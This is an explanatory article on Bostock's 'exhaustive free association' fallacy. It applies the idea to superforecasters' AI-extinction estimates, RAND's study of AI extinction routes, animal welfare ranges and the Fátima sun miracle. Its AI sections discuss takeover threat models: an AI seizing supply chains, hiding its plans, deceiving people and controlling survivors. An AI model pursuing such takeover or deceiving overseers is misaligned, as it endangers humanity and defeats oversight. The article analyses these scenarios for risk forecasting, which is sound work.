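# Exhaustive free association: J Bostock's "The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts"

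## The post and the argument it names

Exhaustive free association (EFA) is a mistake in reasoning in which a person lists the possibilities that come to mind, rules each one out, and concludes that none remain. J Bostock coined the name in *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts*, published on LessWrong on 11 October 2025 under the username Jemist. LessWrong is a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason and make decisions better. Its membership overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the best ways to help others and try to put them into practice. These two communities are the "parts" in the title. Bostock said he was also posting the essay to the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, which he does not normally do.

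Bostock has a doctorate in nanotechnology from Imperial College London and works at Arcadia Impact on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Since 2023 he has also volunteered for PauseAI UK, and he has lobbied members of parliament for a treaty to halt the development of the most advanced AI. So he has a side in one of the disputes he draws on, over forecasts of human extinction from AI. LessWrong's moderators later curated the post, as they do with about three posts a week that they find especially well written or important. Curated posts go to a mailing list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

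Bostock ranks EFA as the worst common bad argument he meets among rationalists and effective altruists. He does not count cases, so the ranking is an impression. A reader can accept his account of the error and still doubt that it is the most common bad argument.

### The form of the step

Bostock gives the pattern in a single line: it's not A, B, C or D, "and I can't think of any more things it could be". Written out for the question whether some event will happen, the argument runs like this:

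1. The event could happen by way of A, B, C or D.
2. A would not work, and neither would B, C or D.
3. No other way comes to mind.
4. So the event will almost certainly not happen.

The first three lines can all be true while the fourth is false. To get from 3 to 4 the arguer needs another premise, which usually goes unspoken: that A to D cover nearly all of the probability. Call whatever the list misses the remainder. If the event can come about in only one of these ways at a time, then

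P(event) = P(event by a listed way) + P(event by a way in the remainder).

Lines 1 and 2 push the first term towards zero but don't change the second. Someone who gives the listed ways a combined probability of 1%, and hasn't considered the remainder, knows only that the total is at least 1%, not that it is close to 1%.

Bostock illustrates the step with verse in a footnote. A "furry fox-frog" who lives in a swamp hears trees falling a long way off. There has been no storm, he has felt no tremor, the river has been low for months, and he has not heard the herd of "elephant-cows" that sometimes knocks a few trees over. He decides the noises must be in his head and walks over to consult his neighbour, the heron-crow-crane. Steamrollers flatten them both while they try to work out what is wrong with his brain.

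The fox-frog is right to rule out the storm, the herd, the tremor and the river. All four are part of life in the swamp as he knows it, but steamrollers are not. His case differs a little from the numbered argument above because he is trying to explain noises that have already happened. When something has certainly happened, ruling out the familiar explanations makes the remaining ones *more* probable. Suppose he started with 90% spread over the four familiar causes, 5% on the noises being imaginary, and 5% on a real cause he has never met. Once he excludes the four, imagination and the unknown cause each have a 50% probability. Nothing he knows about storms or rivers favours one over the other. He settles on imagination because it is the one he can name, and his neighbour doesn't help because she starts from his conclusion.

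Bostock finds the same step in ordinary approaches to computer security, in superforecasters' low estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone, in the charity Rethink Priorities' comparisons of animal welfare, and in a defence of the miracle of the sun reported at Fátima, Portugal, in 1917. He adds that these are illustrations and that his case does not depend on finding every instance. One commenter demonstrated the error in a joke, going through the post's examples in turn (already understands security, has never published an EFA, isn't religious), finding that none applied, and announcing with relief that he or she was evidently immune to the fallacy.

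### When a list is good enough

Bostock thinks listing possibilities is good reasoning if the list is complete, or if it at least covers "most of the probability mass". The second standard is much easier to meet, and it is the one that matters outside mathematics.

Bostock's everyday example is planning a party. Someone who has been to plenty of parties has a good chance of listing everything a new one needs, because they have a reference class, a set of similar past cases to judge the new one by. Past parties suggest items for the list and also show what earlier lists left out. A host who has given twenty parties has probably forgotten the ice at one of them and now remembers to include it.

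But Bostock says the new case must have one obvious reference class, or at least one that is obviously the best and most specific. "Car" is clearly a better class than "mode of transport" for predicting the properties of a Honda. The choice is harder for a horse, which is both a herbivore and a mode of transport. Those classes may lead to conflicting predictions, since a large wild herbivore will probably run away from people and a mode of transport ought to carry them. When the classes conflict like this, past experience no longer shows that the list is nearly complete, because it is unclear which experience counts.

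His other case is mathematical proof. A mathematician may show that a problem reduces to exactly 523 cases and then check all 523. The first step rules out a 524th. The proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n works the same way. There are infinitely many whole numbers, so they cannot be checked one at a time, but each is either even or odd. If n is even, both terms are even and so is their sum. If n is odd, both terms are odd and their sum is again even. Bostock argues that the hard part is reducing the problem to a finite number of cases, which he describes as a reduction "by a factor of infinity", and that checking them is routine. Someone who brainstorms a list and rejects each item has done only the routine checking.

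### Why the faulty version persuades

The good and bad versions of this argument look much the same to a listener. An expert who has seen hundreds of similar cases and a person who has only just thought of the possibilities will both list them and dismiss them one by one. Bostock suggests that the bad version seems credible because it resembles the good one. Reasoning by elimination is also valid and very powerful when the list is exhaustive, so a listener who objects can seem to be objecting to logic.

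He also blames school. Arguments at school and university often take this form, and most of them are right, which leaves some people in what he calls "student mode". He does not explain why they are right, but it is plausibly because a teacher or textbook has usually listed all the options beforehand. A pupil who eliminates three of the four answers to a multiple-choice question can trust the fourth because the examiner included a correct answer, whereas outside the classroom nobody has made sure that the options include one.

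The defence of Fátima that Bostock has in mind is by Ethan Muse, whom he considers so persuasive that he says an audience would judge Muse the winner of a public debate between them. Muse has spent a great deal of time on arguments and counter-arguments. Bostock would have to answer that there is probably some natural explanation that he can't currently think of. He admits that this sounds ridiculous when said aloud, though he believes it.

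A long list can also trap a sceptic, who raises the first three objections that come to mind and finds that the other side has an answer ready for each. The sceptic looks foolish. Worse, an honest sceptic will take the three failures as a sign that a fourth objection would fail as well. Bostock grants that this is a reasonable way to update, but he points to a selection effect. The case is under discussion only because the arguer looked for a flaw and found none. If an obvious objection had worked, the arguer would presumably have found it and dropped the case. The sceptic should therefore have expected the obvious objections to fail whether or not the conclusion is true, so their failure is rather weak evidence about objections that neither side has thought of yet.

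### Advice to both sides

Bostock suggests that a reader who meets a long argument of this kind can notice that it depends on an exhaustive free association, say so to themselves or a few friends, and come back to it later if there is time. This lets the reader withhold belief without first finding the missing possibility. Otherwise, the only options can seem to be spending hours on the evidence looking for the flaw or giving up. He adds that noticing the step is only a small part of the task, since pointing it out takes some courage.

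The charge of exhaustive free association may be too easy to make, since almost any list outside mathematics is incomplete. Bostock warns that crying "Exhaustive Free Association!" is "a rather general counter-argument". LessWrong already had a similar phrase from Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line*, an essay about people who choose a conclusion first and look for arguments afterwards. Yudkowsky told readers to use the idea as a caution about their own thinking, not as a "Fully General Counterargument" against conclusions they dislike. Someone who wants to keep their present beliefs can always dismiss an opponent as a clever arguer, and can just as easily dismiss the opponent's list as incomplete. The charge identifies the premise that needs support, but an accuser who also wants to call the conclusion wrong needs some reason to think that the list leaves out a lot.

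Bostock suggests three replies for someone defending a list. One is to name a reference class, though he calls that a "mud-pit", presumably because people can argue about the choice of class indefinitely. Another is to show that the list is complete. The reply he prefers is to rebuild the argument so that it no longer depends on the list, by turning it around into a set of assumptions, going up a level to a general principle, or going down a level to specific cases. He gives no worked example, but the fox-frog's case can serve as one. Instead of asking which known cause was knocking the trees down, the fox-frog could have started from the principle that anything that fells trees one after another is large and powerful, and could be dangerous if it comes closer. That holds for storms, herds and steamrollers, so he would have had reason to look, or to leave, without having to guess what a steamroller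 was.

### The dispute over the name

Many comments were about the label. The main complaint was that "exhaustive free association" sounds like free association that really was exhaustive, so the name doesn't convey a criticism. Commenters proposed "arguing from (falsely complete) exhaustion", "attempted exhaustive free association", and "false exhaustiveness" or "illusory exhaustiveness". The commenter who suggested the last two also asked Bostock to edit the post before the less clear name caught on.

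One commenter defended the name by arguing that its contradiction is useful. Free association means thinking for a while, seeing what turns up and at some point deciding you are done, which can't guarantee a complete list. Exhaustion in logic has to be rigorous, so anyone who hears the two terms together should notice that they don't fit. The commenter was unsure of this defence, and mentioned a warning from *The Design of Everyday Things*, a book on making objects easy to use, about clever names whose point ordinary people will miss. That doubt seems right, because readers new to the argument need the paradox explained before they can enjoy it.

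Other commenters thought the error already had a name, and several preferred "proof by lack of imagination" or "proof by failure of imagination". Bostock replied that being unable to imagine something is sometimes a sign of good understanding. A person who knows what acids and alkalis are *should* have trouble imagining a solution that is strongly both, but a person with a good model of the world should be able to imagine a power plant that runs on a miniature sun. He added that if one person can easily imagine an AI taking over the world through an internet connection and another cannot imagine it at all, they reach an impasse at once, because "lack of imagination" gives them nothing to discuss except each other's minds.

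Another commenter mentioned "unknown unknowns", the things people do not know that they do not know, and a phrase from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, "what you see is all there is". Kahneman used it for the habit of judging on the information at hand without allowing for what is missing. Both concepts are broader than Bostock's. Kahneman's phrase also covers a snap judgment about a stranger, made without listing any possibilities.

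The harshest critic, RandStrauss, called EFA "a lousy term" and contrasted it with the standard logic of argument by cases, which divides a question into possibilities and deals with each. Such an argument goes wrong when the cases overlap or don't cover the whole domain. Logicians call this error a false dichotomy when there are two cases, and RandStrauss would call it an incomplete case analysis when there are more. On this view, "free association" adds only an insult, because brainstorming the cases or choosing them carefully makes no difference to whether they cover the domain.

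As a point of logic this is correct, and "incomplete case analysis" is the more exact name for the defect. But a reader can apply that name only once someone has found a missing case, and outside mathematics a reader can seldom see what is missing from a list by inspecting it. The reader can often find out how the arguer made the list, which is evidence about how much it has missed. Suppose a mechanic works through a manufacturer's table of known faults, while a driver stands by the road trying to think what could be wrong. Even if they end up with the same five items, it would be reasonable to trust the mechanic's list further. Another commenter classed the error as a form of hasty generalisation but still thought the brainstorming step worth singling out, because that is where people can catch themselves and ask what territory they are trying to map. Bostock's name describes the error less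 exactly than the older names do, but it draws attention to this step, so the reader knows to ask first where the list came from.

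## Estimates of human extinction from AI

Bostock's AI example is a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. By his account, they thought about how an AI could kill everyone, came up with a pandemic, nuclear war and chemical weapons, and decided that none of these was likely to reach everybody. They estimated a probability he remembers as less than 1%. Their list did not include, for example, an AI that takes over the whole supply chain and runs so much industry that the air reaches 150°C, killing everyone as a side effect. Bostock concludes that they "clearly" made a mistake somewhere.

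Bostock does not name the forecasting exercise. A commenter who had taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) thought he meant that one, and the number fits. XPT participants had to write down their reasons, so his description can be compared with what they argued.

### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022, with 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the institute wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions correlates with particular views of long-term risks. Participants refined their forecasts in teams, and each team wrote a rationale summarising its members'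 arguments. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

Superforecasters and AI experts estimated the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2.13%. So they were less dismissive of AI as a danger than the 0.38% suggests, and much of their confidence that it wouldn't cause extinction came from expecting at least 5,000 people to survive a catastrophe.

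Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute used a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which measured how well forecasters predicted the answers of the other superforecasters and experts. This gave them a reason to understand the other participants, but no direct reward for finding a route to extinction that everyone else had missed. The people who scored best tended to give lower estimates of risk. It's unclear whether this makes the lower estimates more credible, since superforecasters are a small social group and may just be good at guessing each other's opinions.

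Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate sample of the public, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the institute changed how it asked the question. XPT participants saw seven earlier estimates of AI risk in their briefing material, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that others had taken the highest published estimates as the "doomer" position and didn't want to go above them. A forecast can therefore be low or high for reasons unrelated to which causes of extinction anyone listed.

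### What the teams wrote

The rationales covered much more than three weapons. Teams argued about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time, whether its goals would conflict with human ones, whether it would gain anything by harming people, and whether people would hand it control of important systems. On timing, some members doubted that current methods could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever work people can. Others pointed to a long history of failed predictions about AI.

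Perhaps the most common argument against extinction was that some people are very hard to reach. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, either of which is more than 5,000. Another argued that an AI at war with its human rivals would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Unlike crossing weapons off a list, this argument, if sound, counts against any deliberate method of killing that has to find people one group at a time, including methods nobody has thought of. It does not count against a change to the whole atmosphere, which would reach the Sahara without any searching.

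Some teams had thought of changes like that. In one rationale, an AI lowers the oxygen level of the atmosphere to stop metals corroding, regardless of the effect on living things. In another, an AI cools the planet because servers run better in the cold. In a third, an AI converts all the Earth's matter into computing hardware. One team discussed an AI trying to control semiconductor supply chains, mining and robot manufacturing, which is the first half of Bostock's scenario. Its members expected people to notice and fight back, and listed the armed forces that might do so.

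So routes of this kind did come up. One team noted that an AGI could develop technologies "not currently contemplated", which in effect allows for routes it hadn't listed. But a rationale shows only that somebody on the team made an argument. The oxygen scenario came from people arguing for higher forecasts, and a teammate who forecast 0.1% may have read it and given it no weight. Other passages look much like what Bostock describes. One team went through nanomachines and new pathogens in turn and listed difficulties with each.

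The commenter who had taken part raised a different objection. In this person's experience, most superforecasters never got as far as listing methods. They tried to imagine how AI could differ enough from normal technology to attempt something like starting a nuclear war, and mostly couldn't think of a way it could be powerful enough to make specific methods worth analysing. The commenter thought "proof by failure of imagination" described this better than Bostock's term.

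If that is right, Bostock is wrong about where the forecasters' mistake occurred, though perhaps not about what kind of mistake it was. They still went from "I can't think of a way" to "there probably isn't one", but about how AI could become powerful rather than how a powerful AI could kill. Telling them about a 150°C atmosphere would have changed very little. A participating superforecaster's account suggests what might have worked instead. Many colleagues saw recent progress in AI as another round of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments. One thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality, and became more open to the idea after someone pointed out the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation.

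Other participants recall little that could be called a search. One said that only about a third of the group joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another recalled a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. These are anecdotes from a few of the teams, and a few absurd answers usually don't change a median much. Still, some of the forecasts behind the 0.38% may not have come from any list.

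### How much timing explains

Someone who doubts that AGI will arrive this century can give a very low probability of extinction without considering how AI might cause it. A survey after the tournament helps measure the effect of this doubt, because it asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction assuming that AGI had arisen by 2070.

| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts |
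|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the tournament's main results because it includes only people who answered the survey, 78 superforecasters and about 20 experts. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or a comparable transformation of the world. Even assuming AGI of this kind, the typical superforecaster gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving to 2100. Doubts about when AGI will arrive therefore can't fully explain the low estimates of extinction risk. Most of these superforecasters must also have thought that AGI would be controllable, would not try to kill everyone, or would fail if it tried.

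Dividing 0.225% by 1% does not give the superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2070, because both figures are group medians. The division would work for one person who thought AI could cause extinction only by way of AGI. Suppose three forecasters give AGI probabilities of 80%, 20% and 10%, and give extinction, if AGI arrives, probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 10%. Their total probabilities of extinction are then 0.8%, 0.02% and 1%, with a median of 0.8%. Multiplying the median for AGI (20%) by the median for extinction given AGI (1%) yields only 0.2%, because the two medians come from different forecasters. The survey also left out the 5,000-survivor threshold, and its conditional questions did not specify that AI had to be the cause, so even the rise from 0.225% to 1% is only a rough measure.

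### Whether the low forecast was a mistake

Two commenters objected to Bostock's "clearly". One argued that superforecasters are good at forecasting, so a gap between their estimate and Bostock's doesn't automatically mean they are wrong. The other said that the superforecasters would probably consider the overheating scenario vanishingly unlikely, so leaving it out did no harm.

This seems right, but a missing route to extinction makes a forecast wrong only if that route has a fair amount of probability. For a superforecaster at 0.38% to reach the experts' 3%, the omitted routes would have to add another 2.6 percentage points, nearly seven times as much as everything already counted. That's possible, but one vivid scenario doesn't establish it. We also can't tell from the figure alone whether 0.38% is the sum of a few listed routes or already includes some probability for unknown ones.

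By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute used them to check the forecasters' accuracy. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Language models did better than expected on three tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts, and in July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across all four results, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

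The four AI results count against one premise behind the low forecasts, the suspicion that AI progress was mostly hype. They all went the same way, but they aren't independent tests, because they all depend on how fast AI improves. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's members, taken individually, beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The institute also found almost no correlation between a participant's short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. The AI results therefore don't show that the more worried forecasters are generally better, nor does the superforecasters' record settle the dispute over existential risk. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI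 exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Prominent people in AI now give far higher numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites estimates of 10–20% for extinction from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% for things going "really, really badly" from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. These are three individuals' estimates, not an update of the XPT, and Amodei's includes outcomes in which many people survive.

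### A different kind of list

One commenter thought the superforecasters went wrong in listing pandemics, nuclear war and chemical attacks, before they ruled any of them out. These are all kinds of disaster that have already killed people, but a species can die out in ways that don't resemble any disaster in its history. The commenter would instead list the conditions people need to live, such as farmland, clean water, a breathable atmosphere and a moderate temperature, and ask whether a runaway AI could take any of them away.

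The commenter asks whether AI agents could become rich enough to outbid humanity for all farmland. People already buy land for data centres, and AI agents can earn money by trading with humans or each other. The commenter finds this scenario harder to dismiss than a nuclear war big enough to kill everyone. It also bears on the argument of the XPT team that relied on armed forces to stop an AI from taking over mining and manufacturing, because it is less clear how an army would respond to a long series of legal purchases than to an attack.

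A list of necessities has an advantage, because biologists know quite well what people need to stay alive, while nobody knows all the ways of depriving them of it. But a forecaster using this list can still miss some of those ways. To answer "no" for farmland, the forecaster has to be confident that an AI has *no* way of taking it, and will probably get there by thinking of some ways and rejecting them, which leaves out any they didn't think of. The list does make a forecaster think about the atmosphere, which a list of weapons would not.

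A classification can also cover the risks without gaps. *TASRA* (2023) sorts large-scale risks from AI by accountability: whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. Every harm that comes from somebody's actions is either deliberate or not. The scheme covers accidents caused by many AI systems interacting in ways nobody anticipated, which are easy to miss when picturing a single hostile machine. The categories don't come with probabilities, though, so a forecaster who puts 0.1% on unintended harm still has to justify that estimate.

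### RAND's three routes

RAND, an American research organisation, published a more systematic attempt at the same problem in May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Bostock doesn't discuss it, but it is closer than the XPT to the argument he describes, because the team examined a short list of routes to extinction one at a time.

Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change as possible routes because these are "commonly perceived as existential risks". That is a reason to examine them first, but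 it doesn't show that they cover most of the probability of extinction, and the choice is open to the commenter's complaint about drawing up a list from familiar disasters.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's findings on each of the three routes, which differed considerably. The team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons under existing constraints. They could neither determine whether extinction from pathogens was likely nor rule it out. The main obstacle was the one the XPT teams had raised, that isolated communities would survive unless something reached them.

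On climate, the team thought that people could survive even if ordinary warming sped up, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But they also found that mass-producing much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they added that it was unclear what AI would contribute. So RAND's short list did include extreme overheating, or at least a deliberate version of it. Of the three routes, the team dismissed one, left another open, and thought the last might refute their hypothesis. Vermeer's public summary, that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about but not impossible, is a judgment about difficulty, not a claim to have ruled out every route.

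Even the RAND team's nuclear finding depends partly on safeguards that exist "at present", the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk* (2026). The team said this could change if governments build AI into their decisions about nuclear weapons or if an AI gains unauthorised access. Vermeer's other reason, that using the world's entire nuclear stockpile would most likely leave survivors, is less likely to become outdated.

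From the three cases together, the team inferred that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. In the report, they said only that extinction would require intent "in the three scenarios examined". In Scientific American, Vermeer drops that qualification and says that without all four capabilities an AI's "extinction project would fail". That may be true of a deliberate project, but the AI in Bostock's scenario has no such project. The overheating there is a by-product of industry, and the three cases can't show that extinction by that route would also require intent.

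Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon also recognised that a capable adversary might combine methods, and that a society already in ruins would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. This is a problem for any argument that rules out routes to extinction one at a time, because humanity might survive either of two catastrophes alone but not one followed by the other.

A rebuttal on LessWrong objected that the team gave no reason why a future AI would restrict itself to these three fields, and described the method as an attempt to look inside the mind of something far more intelligent than the team. It also argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI might likewise take control with relatively few deaths, and could then cause extinction, if it wanted to, by any means and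 over any length of time.

One unconvinced reader asked whether critics should first name a strategy that RAND had missed, since even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools. That is a reasonable request of the rebuttal, which concluded that AI "may well cause human extinction", because showing that RAND's list is incomplete doesn't establish that conclusion. The request is less reasonable for someone who says only that the three routes don't settle the question. Some of the people most worried about AI admit that they struggle to give specifics. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible development, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, told the same reporters that the doomsday arguments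 are "sci-fi".

The reader also thought that bringing in loss of control moved the goalposts, because control of the world would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The reply was that whoever has control can do as they like and need not hurry. This changes the conditions under which the RAND team judged its three weapons, although it doesn't add a fourth. The team had counted two obstacles for an AI, which would have to hide what it was doing until it was too late to stop, and would still have to find the last isolated groups while society collapsed around it. An AI that already governed the survivors would not need to hide and could take as many years as it needed.

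## Animal welfare estimates and the Fatima sun miracle

Bostock makes the same complaint about Rethink Priorities, a charity that tries to estimate how much various animals can suffer or enjoy life compared with a human. He thinks its researchers free-associated twice, first when choosing which animal traits to look for and again when choosing which "theories of consciousness" to weigh. He calls the resulting numbers "essentially meaningless" and would rather read the observations of animal behavior and rely on his intuition.

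### How Rethink Priorities got its numbers

The numbers are welfare ranges, which Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* defines as the difference between the best and worst welfare an individual can have at one time. A donor who knows how a chicken's range compares with a human's can start to compare getting hens out of cages with treating human disease.

The researchers assume hedonism, the view that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. An animal's range then depends on how intense those experiences can get, which nobody can measure directly. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* instead uses proxies, which are abilities that might go with richer feelings. The team chose them based on theories that pleasure and pain motivate an animal, let it compare its options, or help it learn. One proxy is reversal learning, in which an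 animal stops a behaviour that used to bring a reward and switches to another. The team searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for over 100 proxies and scored most of them as present or absent.

The team built several models to turn the scores into welfare ranges, and dropped four of them. One might have seemed biased towards animals, another was missing too much data, and the other two needed assumptions that went beyond the project's own. They combined the remaining models in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the result, to see how widely the results spread. They also adjusted for the chance that a species has no experiences, and for the possibility that some animals experience time faster than people do. The second adjustment is one reason some upper estimates exceed the human figure of 1.

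| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The chicken's 0.332 means roughly that its best and worst experiences are a third as intense as a human's, after allowing for the chance that it has no experiences at all. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person, partly because people live much longer. The estimate for shrimp ranges from zero to more than the human value. Rethink Priorities calls all these figures placeholders. Its researchers find it implausible that bees rank above salmon, but they kept the result because they had no non-arbitrary way to correct it. The page still listed the same figures in August 2026.

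### What a missing theory does to an average

"Free association" unfairly describes how the team meant to choose its traits. Rethink Priorities' earlier plan, *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status*, proposed searching the philosophical literature for characteristics that might matter, finding measurable proxies for them, and only then scoring the animals. It estimated that this would take 5,000 to 7,000 hours of work. The list may still be incomplete, and the researchers say that perhaps they should have included some traits they left out.

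The charge applies even less well to the theories, because Rethink Priorities mostly averages over them instead of ruling them out. A missing theory therefore changes the answer but doesn't necessarily make it worthless.

Suppose three equally weighted theories give some animal a welfare range of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.3. Suppose the researchers missed a fourth theory that deserved 25% of their credence. If the fourth theory gives 0.001, the average should have been 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.001, or about 0.23. If it gives 5, the average should have been about 1.48.

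So adding a missing theory on which the animal hardly matters can lower the average by at most a quarter, while adding one on which it matters enormously can multiply the average several times. Someone who thinks the true figure is a tenth of the published one would have to give about 90% of their credence to unlisted theories.

The table gives medians, which are less sensitive to extreme values than means are. If a missing theory with 25% credence gives very low numbers, the new median is the old 33rd percentile, and if it gives very high numbers, the new median is the old 67th percentile. The shrimp estimate has such a wide range that either shift could still change its median by a large factor.

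A false assumption shared by the listed theories would do more damage than a missing theory. Much of the method depends on the idea that an animal with more of these abilities can have more intense feelings. If that's false, the models will all be wrong, and averaging them won't help. The researchers admit they have no independent way to check their estimates. Their evidence is also very uneven. In its literature review, Rethink Priorities rarely found evidence that an animal *lacks* a trait, and many of the least-studied traits were emotional ones. The team accepts that this may make the estimates too high, and thinks a discount of 25–50% might make sense but one of 90% would not.

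Some omissions were deliberate. For example, the team considered the hypothesis that brains with more neurons contain more conscious subjects, but left it out as too controversial. A critic can dispute that decision, but the team didn't overlook the hypothesis.

David Manheim, commenting on Bostock's post, argued that there is no reason to think most of the probability lies outside the theories people have considered. Consciousness is poorly understood, but there is no opponent exploiting gaps in the list. He thought existing theories were probably wrong but at least near the right answer. However, having no reason to think the truth is off the list doesn't show that the list includes it, and a list of theories about a poorly understood subject is likely to be poor. Still, an average over the listed theories can be useful even if the list is missing a fair amount.

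Bostock's preference for gut feeling doesn't avoid the problem either. A reader who forms an impression from the observations also gives some traits more weight than others, and may not know which. The argument for gut feeling has to be that the published decimals make people too confident, which is a fair worry if someone quotes 0.031 for shrimp without the range.

### The sun at Fátima

On 13 October 1917 a crowd gathered in a field at Fátima, where three children had said that the Virgin Mary would perform a miracle that day. Letters from Bethlehem's *Things I Learned from the Fatima Discourse™* puts the crowd at about 70,000, and other estimates go up to 100,000. It had been raining, and when the clouds parted, many people saw the sun as a pale disc that didn't hurt to look at. They saw it change colour and seem to spin, and some thought it was falling on them. They also saw the people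 and trees around them turn purple or yellow. Some said that their soaked clothes were dry by the end.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *A Buddhist Sun Miracle?*, at least a hundred testimonies about the Fatima sun miracle survive, and only two or three are from people who said they didn't see it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that António Sérgio, a sceptic who was there, attributed the movement to wisps of cloud curling in front of the sun. Philippe Dalleur, a Catholic priest, has argued from the shadows in one photograph of the crowd that the light came from a part of the sky where the sun could not have been. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *Did photos of the 1917 Miracle of the Sun at Fatima prove* (2025) finds his argument unconvincing.

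Ethan Muse, a Catholic, considers the alternatives to a genuine miracle, from hallucinating children to demons, and finds fault with each. He says that producing the spectacle by natural means would have required someone to disperse storm clouds, create two strange light sources and steer them through the lower atmosphere.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, responded with an essay of about 30,000 words on 1 October 2025, ten days before Bostock's post. He found reports of similar sun miracles elsewhere and suggested that the cause might be a little-known optical illusion, which thin cloud could strengthen. Bostock says he will treat the facts as "having been resolved" by this essay. Alexander was much less sure. He hoped he had produced "a very tenuous, skeletal draft of a materialist explanation" and thought he had at best "mildly irritated" the believers. A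 critic of the post quoted both lines against Bostock. Hanania, in *Fatima and the Sample Size Compensation*, read the essay as concluding that nobody can dismiss the idea that something supernatural happened.

Alexander did not settle the question later that month either. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Fatima*, his leading theory was that the crowd had experienced something like fire kasina, a Buddhist practice of meditating on a flame and then on its afterimage. Meditators report spinning discs and colours that fill their whole field of vision. But they usually need far more time than the crowd had to reach the more dramatic effects, and Alexander was "still not thrilled with" the theory.

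### A natural explanation takes shape

Muse replied to the essay on his Substack, Motiva Credibilitatis, with an argument that looks more like a proof by cases than a brainstorm. He argued that a sun dim enough to stare at comfortably was too dim to make people's eyes malfunction, and that a sun bright enough to do so would have forced them to look away. These cases seem exhaustive, since any sun is either comfortable to look at or not, but the argument assumes that a comfortable sun can't also overload the eye.

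In April 2026 Alexander and his wife visited Medjugorje, a village in Bosnia where pilgrims still report sun miracles. One evening, with the sun behind thin cloud, his wife saw it become a pale disc, pulse and change colour. She said it had stopped being painful to look at. About half a minute later the sun looked normal again, and she noticed that she was crying and had a white spot in the middle of her vision, which soon faded. This was only one person at sunset, but Muse's argument rules out this overlap. A week or two later, back in California, she saw the effect again just before a rainstorm.

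Astral Codex Ten's *Waiting For The Miracle* develops this into a theory. Thin cloud makes the sun look dim enough to stare at, but it still leaves a strong afterimage on top of itself. Constant small eye movements smear the afterimage into a coloured, writhing halo. Longer staring tints everything else the viewer sees. Alexander concludes that it was "basically afterimages and eye damage", though he is unhappy with his explanation of the spinning and would like a perceptual psychologist to do better.

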